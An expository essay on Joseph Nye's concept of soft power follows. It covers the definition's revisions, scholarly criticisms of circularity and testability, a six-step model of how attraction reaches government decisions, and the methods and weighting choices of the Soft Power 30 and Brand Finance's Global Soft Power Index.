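# Soft power: when attraction and persuasion change what governments do

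## What soft power is and how it is supposed to work

Soft power is the ability to get what one wants from others by attracting or persuading them, without threatening or paying them. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who also held senior posts in the State Department and the Pentagon, introduced the term in 1990 to describe a side of American strength that counts of soldiers and dollars left out. Its opposite is hard power, which works through force, sanctions, threats and money. A government that offers a loan in return for a vote is using hard power. A country whose films, universities or conduct make foreigners want to side with it has at least potential soft power.

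The word "potentially" matters because foreigners can admire a country while their own government continues to ignore it. A definition can clarify what would have to happen for admiration to change what governments do, but whether it does is a factual question.

### The problem Nye set out to solve

At the end of the 1980s, nearly half of Americans told pollsters that their country was in decline. Nye (1990) disputed this in *Soft Power*, an essay for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. The American share of world output had fallen from more than a third after the Second World War to about 23% by the mid-1970s, but it had held steady since. Nye attributed most of the fall to the recovery of economies that the war had wrecked. No rival had as broad a range of military, economic, scientific and cultural assets.

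But the United States was getting its way less often. In 1953 a minor covert action was enough to put the Shah of Iran back on his throne. Nye found it hard to imagine how many troops it would have taken to do the same in 1979, when Iranians were politically mobilised and nationalist. In Vietnam the Americans could not sustain the cost of fighting among a hostile population.

Nye's explanation was that power had become less "fungible", meaning harder to convert from one kind into another. Frederick II of Prussia could spend a full treasury on infantry, seize the province of Silesia (as he did in 1740) and use its wealth to refill the treasury. A modern great power can rarely do the same. Japan in 1990 had the money for a nuclear arsenal, but the reaction at home and abroad might have left it less able to achieve its goals. Many of the newer problems also could not be solved by pressuring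 another government. Washington could press Peru and still have cocaine on American streets, because a weak Peruvian government could not control the drug gangs. Nye called this the difference between power over countries and power over outcomes.

In *Smart Power*, a book review, Nye (2006) recalled that he had added up American military and economic power and realised that "something was still missing". He thought the usual accounts had overlooked attraction.

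Nye's 1990 essay used the idea of soft power in two different ways. It counted soft power as an additional American asset, which helped the case against decline. It also described soft power as an ability to change what other states do, which is a much stronger claim. Bakalov (2019), in a review of the scholarly literature titled *Whither Soft Power?*, interprets the early version as a metaphor that served Nye in the argument about decline, and only the later version as an attempt at an analytical concept. That seems right, and it explains some of the concept's vagueness.

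### How the definition changed

In 1990 Nye wrote that soft power occurs "when one country gets other countries to want what it wants". He emphasized structure, meaning that a country uses norms and institutions to arrange the situation so that others come to define their interests in ways that suit it. His examples included the International Monetary Fund and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (the forerunner of the World Trade Organization), both of which embodied free-market principles that the United States favored.

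Most later writers quote the definition in Nye's 2004 book *Soft Power*: "the ability to get what you want through attraction rather than coercion or payments". This definition no longer mentions structure, and it now clearly treats money, like force, as hard power. In *The Future of Power* (2011), Nye added the behaviours to the definition. Bakalov quotes them as "framing the agenda, persuading, and eliciting positive attraction". In *Soft Power and the Public Diplomacy Revisited* (2019), Nye cut the list back to attraction and persuasion.

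Bakalov notes that Nye also changed how he distinguished soft power from hard power. In 1990, Nye held that intangible assets such as culture "tended" to go with soft power. In 2004, he distinguished the two by both the behaviour and the tangibility of the asset. By 2011, he relied on behaviour alone and allowed that even armies and economies could produce soft power. The 2011 position is the easiest to defend, because the same asset can serve either kind of power. Ships that shell a port can also bring it drinking water after an earthquake.

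Suppose a government wants its neighbour to close a coal plant near the border. It can threaten a tariff, which is coercion, or offer to pay for a replacement, which is inducement. It can get a regional body to write emissions rules under which keeping the plant open never comes up for discussion, which is agenda-setting. It can use evidence to convince the neighbour's ministers that the smoke is making their citizens ill, which is persuasion. Or the neighbour may close the plant because its citizens already want to copy the first country's clean cities, which is attraction.

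Nye places these on a spectrum from coercion at the hard end to attraction at the soft end, so hard and soft power differ in degree. Agenda-setting fits least well because it can succeed without attraction; the neighbour may bitterly resent the emissions rules. Nye took the idea from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who in the 1960s described how the powerful keep certain questions from ever reaching a decision. Most people use "soft power" to mean attraction and persuasion, the parts whose effect on governments is most in doubt.

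Nye argued for using soft power together with hard power. In *Soft Power*, a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York, Nye (2004) said that a country becomes a "smart power" when it learns to combine the two. "Smart power" is therefore a strategy, not a third kind of power. One reason he gave for combining them, in the talk *The Future of Power* (Nye and Myers, 2011), is that a state whose armed strength is growing frightens its neighbours into coalitions against it, and attraction can reduce some of that fear. He also thought that Washington had the mixture badly wrong. *Soft Power and Higher Education* put American spending on public diplomacy and international broadcasting at a little over a billion dollars a year, against a defence budget of more than 400 billion.

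### Where the attraction comes from

Nye names three sources of soft power, and in his 2004 book he attaches a condition to each. A country's culture is a source only in places where people like it. Its political values are a source if it practises them, both in its domestic affairs and in its dealings with other countries. Its foreign policies are a source if people elsewhere think them legitimate and morally right.

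People tend to forget that soft power works only under certain conditions. Kim Jong Il, the North Korean dictator, reportedly liked pizza and American videos, but this did not affect his nuclear programme. Serbs ate at McDonald's while supporting Slobodan Milošević. The same Hollywood film may make the United States more appealing in Latin America and less appealing in Saudi Arabia, and within Iran it may repel the ruling clerics but attract the young. A country can also lose appeal by failing to live up to its values, and Nye's example is racial segregation, which hurt the United States' standing in Africa in the 1950s despite its stated ideals.

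Nye uses Argentina as an example of how foreign policy can produce soft power. In the 1970s President Jimmy Carter pressed its military government on human rights, and the generals rejected the pressure. Some of the Peronists they had imprisoned later came to power, and in the early 1990s the Argentine government supported American policies at the United Nations and in the Balkans. Then the economy collapsed, the United States did not rescue it, and the goodwill faded. Nye asserts the link between Carter's policy and Argentina's later support more than he demonstrates it, since a government can have many reasons to side with a superpower. The example does show that he expects soft power to work over decades.

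A government controls little of its country's soft power. A president can order an army abroad but cannot order a film studio to make the country look good, and in the Vietnam years American popular culture often worked against official policy. Foreign policy is the source of soft power that leaders control most directly, and it can change opinion quickly. When the standing of the United States fell steeply in the polls after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, most people with unfavourable views blamed the Bush administration and its policies, but majorities in most countries still admired American technology, music and films. Anyone who claims that a country's popularity moves other governments therefore has to specify what about the country is popular.

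### Resources, outcomes and conversion

Nye objects to the common view that a country's power consists of resources such as population, territory, oil and tanks, because the countries with the most resources do not always get what they want. A winning poker hand is no use in a game of bridge, and a bad player can lose with it even at poker. Britain and France had more tanks than Germany before France fell in 1940. The United States had far greater resources than Vietnam and lost the war. Nye had already argued in the 1990 essay that a country shows its power by getting other states to act differently, whatever assets it holds.

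The same test has to apply to soft power. Polls and focus groups can establish whether a country's culture or policies attract people, but this measures a resource. Whether the attraction then produces the policy that the country wanted "has to be judged in particular cases", Nye says in the 2004 book. Conversion is the step in which popularity, culture or a persuasive message changes a government's decision. Nye holds that it takes well-designed strategy and skilful leadership, but that is true of every kind of power and therefore not very informative.

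He is more helpful on how to avoid seeing power where there is none. A man who shouts "Jump!" at children who love jumping has not shown any power over them. Before crediting attraction with a government's decision, one needs some idea of what the government would have done anyway. This is hard to work out for soft power, because countries that like each other usually also have common interests, common enemies and a good deal of trade, which could explain the decision too.

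### Two routes to a government

*The Future of Power* by Nye, as summarised by Bakalov, describes two models of how attraction and persuasion influence a government's decisions. In the direct model, a country attracts or persuades the officials who decide, and they change course. In the indirect model, it attracts or persuades the public, which then presses its leaders or limits what they dare to do. Hard power can also work in both ways. Sanctions can freeze a ruling family's bank accounts or put economic pressure on a whole population in the hope that it turns on its rulers.

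Nye's favourite example of the direct route is Aleksandr Yakovlev, who studied at Columbia University in 1958 under a US-Soviet exchange. Yakovlev later joined the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top decision-making body, and Nye calls him a key liberalising influence on Mikhail Gorbachev. An exchange programme needs only one or two such people to matter, so the direct route is cheap if it works but very hard to plan.

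Nye illustrates the indirect route with a case in which unpopularity hurt the United States. In 2003, American commanders wanted to send the Fourth Infantry Division through Turkey into northern Iraq. Nye says the Turkish government might have agreed, but the United States had become so unpopular that parliament refused. The division had to go around by sea and arrived late.

Bakalov criticises Nye for leaving the mechanism underdeveloped, since the models run from resources through behaviour to an outcome with little about the parts in between. Nye also argues that soft power works more slowly than hard power and suits broad aims, such as the spread of democracy, better than specific requests. That may be true, but it makes failure hard to identify, because defenders of soft power can always say that results need more time.

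### Six steps from message to decision

The political scientists Goldsmith and Horiuchi wanted to test Nye's theory on data but thought it was too incomplete to test, so *In Search of Soft Power* tries to supply the missing parts. For example, Nye observed that over twenty years American music and films had become more popular in Britain, France and Germany, while support there for American policies had fallen. His account gives no way to tell whether this is evidence for or against the theory.

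They answer that leaders worry about how voters will react to a particular choice, such as signing a treaty or going to war, and care very little whether those voters like American shoes. Culture, values and reputation still matter because they affect how people judge what a country is doing now, sometimes to the country's disadvantage. Someone who reveres American ideals of human rights may oppose the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay for that reason.

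They then break the process into six stages, for a country A that wants something from a country B:

1. A sends a message to an audience in B.
2. At least one audience that matters in B receives it.
3. People in B assess what it means and discuss it among themselves, often with politicians and the press telling them how to take it.
4. Views or priorities change in a way that matters politically.
5. If the issue is salient, meaning that the mass public (or another pivotal group) cares about it when the decision falls due, the change shifts the domestic political costs and benefits of the choice.
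6. If the leaders see enough benefit over cost, the government changes what it does.

The first four steps concern public opinion, which surveys can track, but the last two concern government. When voters do not care about an issue, a leader loses nothing by going against their view, so opinion can shift a long way without changing policy. In Goldsmith and Horiuchi's own test, which used decisions governments made in 2003, the effect was largest on the issue they judged most salient.

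But salience makes opinion count whichever way it leans, so a government asking for something that foreigners dislike would do better if they never heard about the request.

The chain can break at the fifth step, as in this invented case. A large country wants a smaller neighbour to adopt its standard for railway signals. It pays for a touring exhibition and a television series, and its ambassador gives interviews about friendship. People watch the series, newspapers discuss it kindly, and over two years the share of the neighbour's public that approves of the large country's foreign policy rises from 45% to 60%. But voters do not choose parties for their policy on railway signals, and the transport minister has a signal-maker in his constituency whose owner will be furious if the contract goes abroad. He keeps the old standard, and nobody outside the industry notices. The same rise of 15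 percentage points might have decided the matter if the request had been for a naval base, which voters would be more likely to care about.

Long chains are also fragile because the risk of failure compounds with each step. If, for illustration, each step succeeded four times in five once the one before it had, the whole sequence would succeed only about one time in four. A campaign can therefore have good odds at every stage and still usually fail.

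The six steps describe the indirect route best, partly because Goldsmith and Horiuchi had little comparable data on elite opinion and so studied the mass public. On the direct route, the message goes to the person who decides, so a change of view at the fourth step may be nearly enough. But a minister whom a foreign government has won over still has to consider colleagues, a budget and voters, and may judge that the drawbacks of acting are too great. The following sections examine the step at which each case succeeded or failed, whether it involves a broadcast, a summit or a chatbot.

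## Objections to the concept

Bakalov found that scholars of soft power agree the concept is flawed but disagree on how to fix it. A tighter definition would resolve some of their objections. Others, if correct, would mean that attraction never had the effects Nye credits to it.

### Is the explanation circular?

Explanations that appeal to soft power can be circular. Suppose a small country signs a treaty that a large one wanted, and a commentator attributes the signature to the large country's soft power. If his only evidence for the soft power is the signature, he has explained nothing. Nye's definitions make this mistake easy. His 2021 article *Soft Power: The Evolution of a Concept* replies to several criticisms but still defines power in social situations as the ability to affect others to get the outcomes one wants.

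Nye's distinction between resources and outcomes avoids circularity, because polls taken before a government decides give evidence of attraction that does not depend on the decision. This works only if a writer keeps resources and outcomes apart, and Nye often does not. Lock, in *Soft Power and Strategy*, points out that Nye warns against the "vehicle fallacy", mistaking a resource for power itself, but then writes of soft power as something a country can produce, enhance or squander. Published rankings of soft power have the same problem when they count resources.

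Nye's list of sources is circular in a smaller way. If culture counts only where people find it attractive, the list amounts to little more than the claim that whatever attracts people attracts them. In *Power, Soft or Deep?*, Baumann and Cramer (2017) found that Nye's books also list charisma, expertise, public goods, a successful economy and a competent military as sources, and they wonder whether almost anything could count. A researcher can avoid the circularity by naming the source first and then finding out separately whether people like it.

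### Could any result count against it?

Nye's account of soft power would fit a rise in support, a fall, or no change. In Europe, for example, American films gained fans while American policies lost support. A critic can call this a failure of the theory, since people liked the culture but this produced no support. A defender can answer that unpopular policies lowered opinion, which would have fallen further without the films, or that the benefit is still to come. Any of these could be true.

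Nye's advice to judge "in particular cases" is sound, since historians often establish causes in single cases. They usually do so by process tracing, which means following the evidence step by step from the supposed cause to the decision. Nye's advice calls for this kind of test, but according to Bakalov, he thought it would be "very expensive and very cumbersome" and left it to journalists and historians.

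Nye explains why the results of soft power are hard to see. In a passage quoted in *What's the Matter with Soft Power?* (2025), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, he says that the target has more control over the outcome than it usually has with hard power. That is probably true of attraction, but it can also excuse every failure, as can his point that results come slowly.

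The same objection applies to Nye's remark in his 2004 book that soft power "depends on willing receivers". *Session 7*, a course reader by the historian Martin Kramer, reprints the passage, in which Nye argues that the cultural gap made the Middle East less receptive to American soft power than post-war Europe had been. After the attacks of September 2001, American television advertisements showing Muslims living well in the United States had little effect on viewers there. Nye cites critics who said that nobody had run polls and focus groups first, and that many viewers were more worried about American policies than about American domestic life. That is a good explanation, and a survey could have tested it before anyone made the advertisements. But "willing receivers" is a prediction only if researchers can measure willingness in advance, because a lack of willingness inferred from a campaign's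 failure cannot explain that failure.

Judging the theory by cases also requires a rule about which evidence to include. Baumann and Cramer object that when Nye credits Carter's human rights policy with winning over Argentina, he leaves out Washington's support for the country's military junta under other presidents, which presumably reduced goodwill toward the United States. Critics are right that the theory as Nye left it is untestable, but a more careful version could be tested.

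### Where does the attraction come from?

Nye says little about why some things attract people and others do not. Janice Bially Mattern, a scholar of international relations, argued in the journal *Millennium* in 2005 that writers on soft power rely on two answers: either things are attractive by nature, or speakers make them attractive by persuasive argument. She thinks neither is plausible in world politics. In her view, speakers create attraction through "representational force", a form of coercion that works through language instead of violence, so soft power is a continuation of hard power by different means.

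George W. Bush's warning in September 2001 shows how a threat could be mistaken for attraction. He told every nation that it was either with the United States or with the terrorists. A government that thought of itself as decent but doubted American strategy could no longer comfortably stay undecided, because Bush had equated indecision with supporting terrorists. If it then declared solidarity with the United States, an observer might record attraction, although the government had yielded to a threat to its reputation and self-image.

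Nye replied in 2007 that one can treat the appeal of a value such as democracy as natural in the short term while accepting that it may fade in the long term. Lock finds this unconvincing because it credits the United States with creating democracy's high standing and treats everyone else as merely subject to its appeal. He gives the example of a teenager who buys fashionable clothes to attract a classmate and sees this as gaining power, while the parents see it as obeying fashion. Lock argues that values, like fashions, belong to a whole society, so no single country can own them or decide what they mean.

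One of Nye's own examples supports Lock here. The Saudi ruling family agreed to spread Wahhabism, a strict form of Islam, and the appeal of radical Islamism eventually helped Osama bin Laden, who wanted to overthrow that family.

Nye's reply is good enough for a diplomat, who has to work with people's current tastes, but it does not address Bially Mattern's question of whether people came by those tastes freely. Her own conclusion is also too strong. It depends on the factual claim that honest argument has almost no power between countries, and one coercive speech does not establish that for student exchanges or documentaries. *Traversing the soft/hard power binary*, an article on the territorial dispute between China and Japan, goes further and argues that neither kind of power can exist without the other. That may be true of the way governments talk about themselves. But a speech and a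 blockade still affect a country's coal supply differently, and one can still ask which of them changed its policy.

In 1974, the political theorist Steven Lukes suggested that the supreme exercise of power might be to give people the desires one wants them to have, so that they never think of resisting. Contented people may therefore still be under somebody's power. Lukes later complained that Nye's concept was too blunt. It covers both a campaigner who gives people reasons and a ruler who stops them from imagining any alternative.

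Nye accepts part of this. He says that soft power is not a moral category, that "it is not necessarily better to twist minds than to twist arms", and that bin Laden had soft power too. This answers anyone who thought he was recommending attraction as inherently benign. But it fits badly with his definition, since someone whose mind has been twisted has not exactly been attracted. In the 2021 article Nye rightly discusses the boundary between attracting people and twisting their minds in terms of coercion and voluntary choice, but he still needs a way to tell when a choice is voluntary.

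Lukes's account has the same difficulty. He holds that this kind of power works against people's real interests, meaning what they would choose if they were free of it. Baumann and Cramer note that this is circular, because one has to know whether power is present before one can identify the interests that would reveal it. A rough practical test is to tell the audience who was addressing them and how, and then ask for their view again. People who received good reasons should mostly keep their view, and people who were tricked may not.

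### Do interests and hard power do the work?

Realists, who see military strength and national interest as the main forces in international relations, argue that governments follow their interests and defer to states that can help or hurt them. People also tend to like countries that protect them, trade with them or win. On this view, admiration and cooperation appear together because both come from strength and common interests, and cooperation would continue without the admiration. The historian Niall Ferguson called soft power "merely the velvet glove concealing an iron hand". The strategist Colin Gray argued in 2011 that attraction adds little where countries already agree and does not work where their interests or cultures conflict.

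China's relations with its neighbours show why realists are suspicious of the concept. *China Engages Asia*, an essay from Singapore's Civil Service College, argues that there is little soft power involved when a government wants good relations with China for its market and investment, especially if the government suspects that it could lose them by departing from China's view of the world, for example on Taiwan. Anyone who studies China's appeal should therefore first exclude the economic part.

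Nye's general answer is that he never claimed soft power was more than one component of power, and that it is rarely sufficient alone. When hard-line sceptics pointed out that American culture repelled bin Laden and his followers, he answered that the people worth attracting were the moderates whom the extremists hoped to recruit. He quoted a leaked memo by Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, who had once claimed not to know what soft power was. In it, Rumsfeld asked whether the United States was capturing, killing or deterring more terrorists every day than radical clerics were recruiting.

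The reply shows that attraction can matter to individuals deciding whether to join a movement. But the realists deny that governments change their minds because people like the United States, and the reply does not show that any government has. Ferguson's quip also needs evidence. Gray's argument is better, but he overlooks decisions in which a government's interests are nearly balanced or its cabinet is split, when modest pressure from public opinion might be enough to change the outcome.

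To settle whether attraction changes what governments do, one needs a case where a country's popularity changes while interests and military strength stay the same. The collapse in American standing over Iraq is useful because American wealth and military strength changed very little in those months.

### A confused definition of something real

Baumann and Cramer make the most careful case against Nye's definition, and it depends on a distinction between preferences and goals. A preference is a fairly stable ranking of what a person would like, while a goal is what the person sets out to do, given those preferences and their view of the circumstances. A woman who prefers walking when it is sunny and reading when it rains will change her goal if she sees clouds, but her preferences will stay the same. Likewise, a robbery victim who meant to keep his wallet will decide to hand it over when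 threatened, but he preferred his life to his wallet all along.

Threats and payments, then, change goals. Soft power is supposed to be different because it shapes what others want, so it ought to change preferences. Baumann and Cramer check Nye's three means against this standard:

- **Agenda-setting** fails, because keeping a subject off the table at NATO does not alter what any member thinks about it.
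- **Rational persuasion** can change goals and perhaps preferences, but they see no power over anyone in it. Recognising a good argument takes at least as much ability as making one. Manipulation would be power over someone, but it is hardly soft.
- **Attraction** mostly works on preferences that people already have. Migrants move to a rich country because they wanted to be better off anyway. Firms copy a successful competitor in order to drive it out of the market.

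Some critics conclude that Nye's general statements are too vague to use and that his examples do not fit them. Others have found similar confusion. Bakalov notes that in one 2011 work Nye treated agenda-setting and the shaping of beliefs as soft power, and threats and rewards as the basis of hard power. In another work from the same year, Nye said that soft power fits all three.

Baumann and Cramer still think Nye was trying to describe something real: power over other people's preferences. They suggest that one can gain this power by changing the surroundings in which people form their tastes, as employers do, or by controlling their information or working on their fears and self-confidence. One can also supply the terms in which people interpret their own wishes, or influence which wishes they think it right to have. None of these methods need be soft, and Baumann and Cramer joke that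 "deep power" would be a better name if it did not sound pretentious.

Nye could reject Baumann and Cramer's premise that power means securing cooperation from the unwilling, since he has long written of power *with* others, in which both sides gain. Baumann and Cramer answer that this leaves no interesting sense of "power", but that is largely a dispute about a word. The distinction between goals and preferences matters more, and it counts against Nye in a way they do not mention. In the six-step chain from message to decision, leaders give way because voters have made refusal politically damaging, so their goals change but their preferences may not. A country can therefore use attraction to get what it wants from a government that never comes to want the same thing.

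### Dropping the general category

Todd Hall (2010), in *An Unclear Attraction*, goes further, proposing to drop soft power as a category of analysis and study the separate mechanisms instead. The argument is that a category helps explain things only if its members work in roughly the same way. Aleksandr Yakovlev's year at Columbia could affect Soviet policy only through his own career, over decades, whereas Turkish voters' anger in 2003 influenced parliament within months. Scholars class both as soft power, but a finding about one gives almost no guidance about the other.

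Everyday usage has made the concept more confusing. *Not everything outside the Pentagon is "soft power"* (2021), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, criticizes applying the term to any foreign policy that does not involve armed force or economic sanctions. A 2025 post on the same blog adds that the usual vocabulary confuses the type of capability with the way a government uses it, even though armed forces can attract and culture can coerce.

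Nye defends the general term by arguing that it filled a gap in the usual accounts of power. In The Strategist's *Whatever happened to soft power?* he points to a virtual Summit for Democracy that drew representatives from more than 100 countries. China, which was not invited, responded by promoting its own, supposedly more stable, type of democracy. Nye calls this a great-power competition over soft power. It shows that governments think attraction is worth competing for, though they could be wrong.

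Hall's proposal is better for research. Speakers can still use "soft power" as a loose label, as long as nobody presents it as the cause of a decision.

### What a testable version must specify

The claim that American films give the United States soft power in France cannot be proved wrong, because it does not say which decisions the films should affect. A testable version would specify a decision, such as a vote in the French parliament on a trade treaty that Washington wanted. It would also specify whose liking for American films should affect the vote, and how. For example, deputies from districts with many fans might hear more from constituents in favour of the treaty.

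To test whether American films helped Washington get its treaty, a researcher would measure how much French voters liked the films before the vote, and estimate from France's trade and alliances how the deputies would have voted anyway. She would check whether voters had heard of the treaty and cared about it. She would also need evidence that its supporters agreed with it and were not just afraid of being called anti-American. She would have to choose a deadline and say what would count as failure. If, by that date, districts with many fans of American films had pressed no harder for the treaty than similar districts without them, then the films did not help Washington get it.

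## The Soft Power 30 and the Global Soft Power Index

Two published rankings try to measure how attractive a country is with a single score. The Soft Power 30 came out every year from 2015 to 2019, and McClory's *The Soft Power 30* (2019) describes the last edition. Brand Finance's *Global Soft Power Index 2026* (2026) is the seventh yearly survey in its series and ranks all 193 members of the United Nations. In both rankings, the order of the scores depends heavily on the designers' choices.

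### How Portland scored countries

Portland, the communications consultancy behind the Soft Power 30, gathered data on 60 countries and published the top 30. In 2019 statistics made up 65% of each country's score and opinion polls the other 35%. The statistics, which Portland called "objective data", fell into six categories:

- Culture: tourist arrivals, music exports and sporting success, among others.
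- Education: the quality of universities, academic publications and the number of foreign students.
- Engagement: embassies, membership of international organisations and overseas aid.
- Digital: internet connections, online public services and diplomats' use of social media.
- Enterprise: competitiveness, corruption and capacity for innovation.
- Government: individual freedom, human development, violence and the effectiveness of the state.

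Portland polled 500 people in each of 25 countries. They rated foreign countries from 0 to 10 on cuisine, technology, luxury goods, contribution to world culture, welcome to tourists and approach to global affairs, and on how much they would like to go there to live, work or study. They also rated how favourably they saw each country overall. Portland then ran a regression to estimate how well each of the seven specific ratings predicted the overall one, and used the results to set the weights, which ranged from 5.2% to 31%. McClory says that opinion of a country's foreign policy does most to shape opinion of the country as a whole. The method is a reasonable way to find out what goes with liking a country, but it doesn't measure whether governments act on that liking.

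The statistics were in different units, such as numbers of embassies and values of music exports, so they had to be put on a common scale before they could be combined. McClory and Harvey, who explained the method in 2016, took a country's figure, subtracted the lowest figure for any country, and divided by the gap between the highest and the lowest. For example, if the best-represented country has 270 embassies and the worst has 20, a country with 145 scores (145 − 20) / (270 − 20) = 0.5. Within each category, every statistic counted equally because they could find no justification in the literature for any other weighting. Equal weighting is still a judgement, for example that music exports matter as much as tourist arrivals.

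### How five percentage points can change the order

Before 2019, the statistics counted for 70% and the polls for 30%. McClory acknowledges that Portland chose this split by judgment rather than by formula. It favoured the statistics because they were closer to what a government could change through policy. In 2019 it moved to 65% and 35% because it was polling more people and the statistics always ran a year behind. The original reason for favouring the statistics is odd, because although governments would like to know what they can change, this has no bearing on what foreigners find attractive.

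Two hypothetical countries illustrate why a shift of five percentage points could matter. Country A has excellent universities and many embassies but a poor image abroad. Country B has weaker universities and fewer embassies but is better liked.

| | Statistics | Polls | Score at 70/30 | Score at 65/35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 60 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Country B | 72 | 76 | 73.2 | 73.4 |

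Country A ranks above country B under the old weights and below it under the new ones, even though foreigners' opinions of both have not changed. A leads by 8 points on the statistics and trails by 16 on the polls, so the two tie when the statistics make up exactly two-thirds of the score. Portland's change lowered the statistics' share from above two-thirds to below it.

The change in weights may also have lowered the United States' rank in 2019, when Sweden came fourth with 77.41 and the United States fifth with 77.40. With everything else unchanged, an American lead of even a fifth of a point on the statistics would have put the United States ahead under the old weights. It may well have had such a lead, since it came first in three of the six categories. In the same year Portland also replaced four of the 25 countries it polled and dropped two of its statistics. McClory concedes that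 Sweden's margin was the slimmest possible, but he still treats fifth place as a further decline in American soft power.

He claims less for the ranking as a whole, which he says measures "the potential for influence". He treats it as the first of five steps in Nye's account of conversion, the step where a government takes stock of its resources.

### How Brand Finance scores countries

Brand Finance, a London firm best known for valuing company brands, bases the Global Soft Power Index on surveys alone. For the 2026 edition, it surveyed 159,459 people online in 102 countries and 54 languages. In hard-to-reach countries, it recruited respondents through digital advertising, which presumably missed people who are rarely online, though it set quotas for age, gender and region.

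Each person saw a random selection of countries and said how well they knew each one, which gives its Familiarity score. Those who knew a country at least a little then rated its Reputation from 0 to 10 and its Influence in their own country from 0 to 5. They also ticked whichever of 35 attributes they associated with it, such as "trustworthy", "food the world loves" and "strong and stable economy". The formula is:

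Score = 30% Influence + 10% Familiarity + 10% Reputation + 50% attributes

Brand Finance uses regression to weight each attribute by how well it predicts Influence and Reputation. It gives Influence the largest weight because it wants an "action-oriented" definition of soft power.

The Global Soft Power Index score comes from 38 survey items, fewer than the often-quoted 55 metrics. The 55 are the 35 attributes, the eight groups into which they fall, six general measures (one of which is the final score itself) and six measures of whether people would recommend the country for things like investment or study, which do not count towards the score.

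Brand Finance also chooses how much each country's opinions count. It divides half the weight equally among the surveyed countries and the other half by population, with an adjustment in favour of countries where people are familiar with the one they are rating. People's views of their own country do not count, so the Chinese public has a large say in the American score and none in China's. In the index's first two years, Brand Finance also surveyed specialists, including policymakers. It dropped them because their answers resembled the public's, and it could then afford larger samples. That may be fine for tourism, but the index now has no data on the officials whom a government would have to win over on the direct route.

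### First overall and 26th for reputation

The United States scored 79.5 points in the 2025 edition, its highest score ever according to *Global Soft Power Index 2025*, an infographic for the Kenyan newspaper *The Star* (Bett, 2025). In 2026 it still ranked first, with 74.9, although its score fell more than any other country's. China came second with 73.5, up 0.7, and Japan rose to third with 70.6, ahead of the United Kingdom with 69.2.

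For Reputation, however, the United States fell 11 places to 26th. China overtook it for the first time, ranking 18th. Switzerland came first. The United States ranked 98th for generosity, 99th for good relations with other countries and 156th for friendliness. Brand Finance links these falls to President Trump's tariffs, cuts to foreign aid and immigration policies.

The United States kept its place because it still ranked first for Familiarity and Influence, which together carry four times the weight of Reputation. If a country's Reputation score fell by 20 points out of 100 and nothing else changed, its total would fall by only 2. Familiarity may even rise when a government's bad behaviour dominates the news. The attributes can also favour a famous country, because respondents tick a box to show admiration, but leaving it empty does not show disapproval. A leader whom a quarter of people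 adore and the rest detest could therefore outscore one whom everybody mildly respects. This may be why the United States also came first for "internationally admired government leaders" while falling to 57th for trustworthiness.

The Influence question causes more trouble, because it measures how much influence a country has but not how the country gets it. People could truthfully call a neighbouring country "extremely influential" because it had just cut off their gas supply, yet Brand Finance's own definition of soft power excludes coercion. Russia rose two places to 14th in 2026. North Korea, which had sent troops to fight for Russia against Ukraine, gained more points than any other country in the top 100, and even Americans rated it as more influential than before. The firm attributes such gains to military visibility and propaganda, and doubts that such visibility sustains soft power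 for long, but its formula counts influence gained this way the same as influence gained through a popular cuisine.

A country that ranks first is therefore very well known, and people believe it has a lot of influence. To find out whether another country's voters would object to an alliance, a foreign ministry would learn more from the Reputation answers in that country, or from the Pew Research Center's surveys of how favourably people see the United States, than from the overall rank.

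### Do the rankings measure soft power?

*An Overdue Critical Look at Soft Power Measurement* (Yun 2018) examines the construct validity of the Soft Power 30, that is, whether the index measures soft power. One standard check is whether measures of different things give different results.

The Global Soft Power Index does badly at separating one quality of a country from another. Across countries, scores for environmental sustainability have a correlation of 0.97 with scores for business and trade, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in perfect step. Their correlation with scores for international relations is 0.93. Brand Finance concludes that a green image helps to build soft power. A simpler explanation is that people have one general impression of a country and rate its individual attributes to match. The 2026 results also fit this explanation, since the United States lost points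 on everything except Familiarity, including matters that the firm calls "objectively unrelated" to the president's policies. If so, the index's 35 attributes contain much less information than 35 independent measures would.

The scores also change in ways that are hard to reconcile with an asset that takes decades to build. *Global Soft Power Index 2025* (Jagodzinski, 2025) reported that strong nations were pulling away from weak ones, because the top ten had gained 0.9 points on average and the bottom ten had lost 3.0. In the next year's scores, the top ten lost an average of 1.9 points and the bottom ten gained 0.9. Few people know countries such as Nauru and Kiribati, so their scores can fluctuate from year to year.

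Portland's index has a different weakness. It gives a country credit for things that foreigners may never notice. McClory attributes much of the American fall in 2019 to the Government category, and mentions the long federal shutdown, the homicide rate and Americans' distrust of their own government. These may well put foreigners off, but the polls were meant to measure that directly, and most people in Jakarta don't know the American homicide rate.

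Nisbett and Rofe (2022), in *Soft Power Polls and the Fate of Liberal Democracy*, examined the Soft Power 30 and an older ranking by the magazine *Monocle*. They found "substantial methodological flaws" but thought these mattered less than the rankings' political effect. They argue that the rankings overstate the dominance of the Western liberal order and help to legitimise autocracies by celebrating their gains. The concern about publicity for autocracies is fair, since the 2026 Brand Finance report carries an article on China by two correspondents of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. But leaving autocracies out would make the measurement worse, because if many Indonesians admire Russia, a survey of Indonesians ought to record it.

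### Letting a statistical method choose the weights

In *Measuring Soft Power*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Cevik and Padilha (2024) tried to avoid choosing the weights by hand. They collected 29 statistics in six categories, with full coverage of 66 countries from 2007 to 2021. They put each statistic on a common scale by subtracting the average across countries and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much countries vary, and then applied principal component analysis.

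Principal component analysis is useful because many statistics are correlated. Countries with high scores in mathematics tests, for example, usually have high scores in reading as well. The technique finds the weighted combination of statistics on which countries differ most, then a second combination, unrelated to the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. A statistic receives a large weight if it features strongly in the combinations that account for most of the differences.

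For the Education category, Cevik and Padilha reduced eight statistics to two combinations, which accounted for 71% and 12% of the variation. Mathematics scores had a weight of 0.20 in the first combination and 0.13 in the second, giving a combined figure of 0.20 × 0.71 + 0.13 × 0.12, or about 0.16. Dividing this by 0.73, the total for all the statistics, gives a final weight of 0.22. Science tests received 0.21, reading tests 0.19 and academic journal articles 0.33. Education spending and the share of people with a degree received 0.02 each, while years of schooling and primary school completion were dropped.

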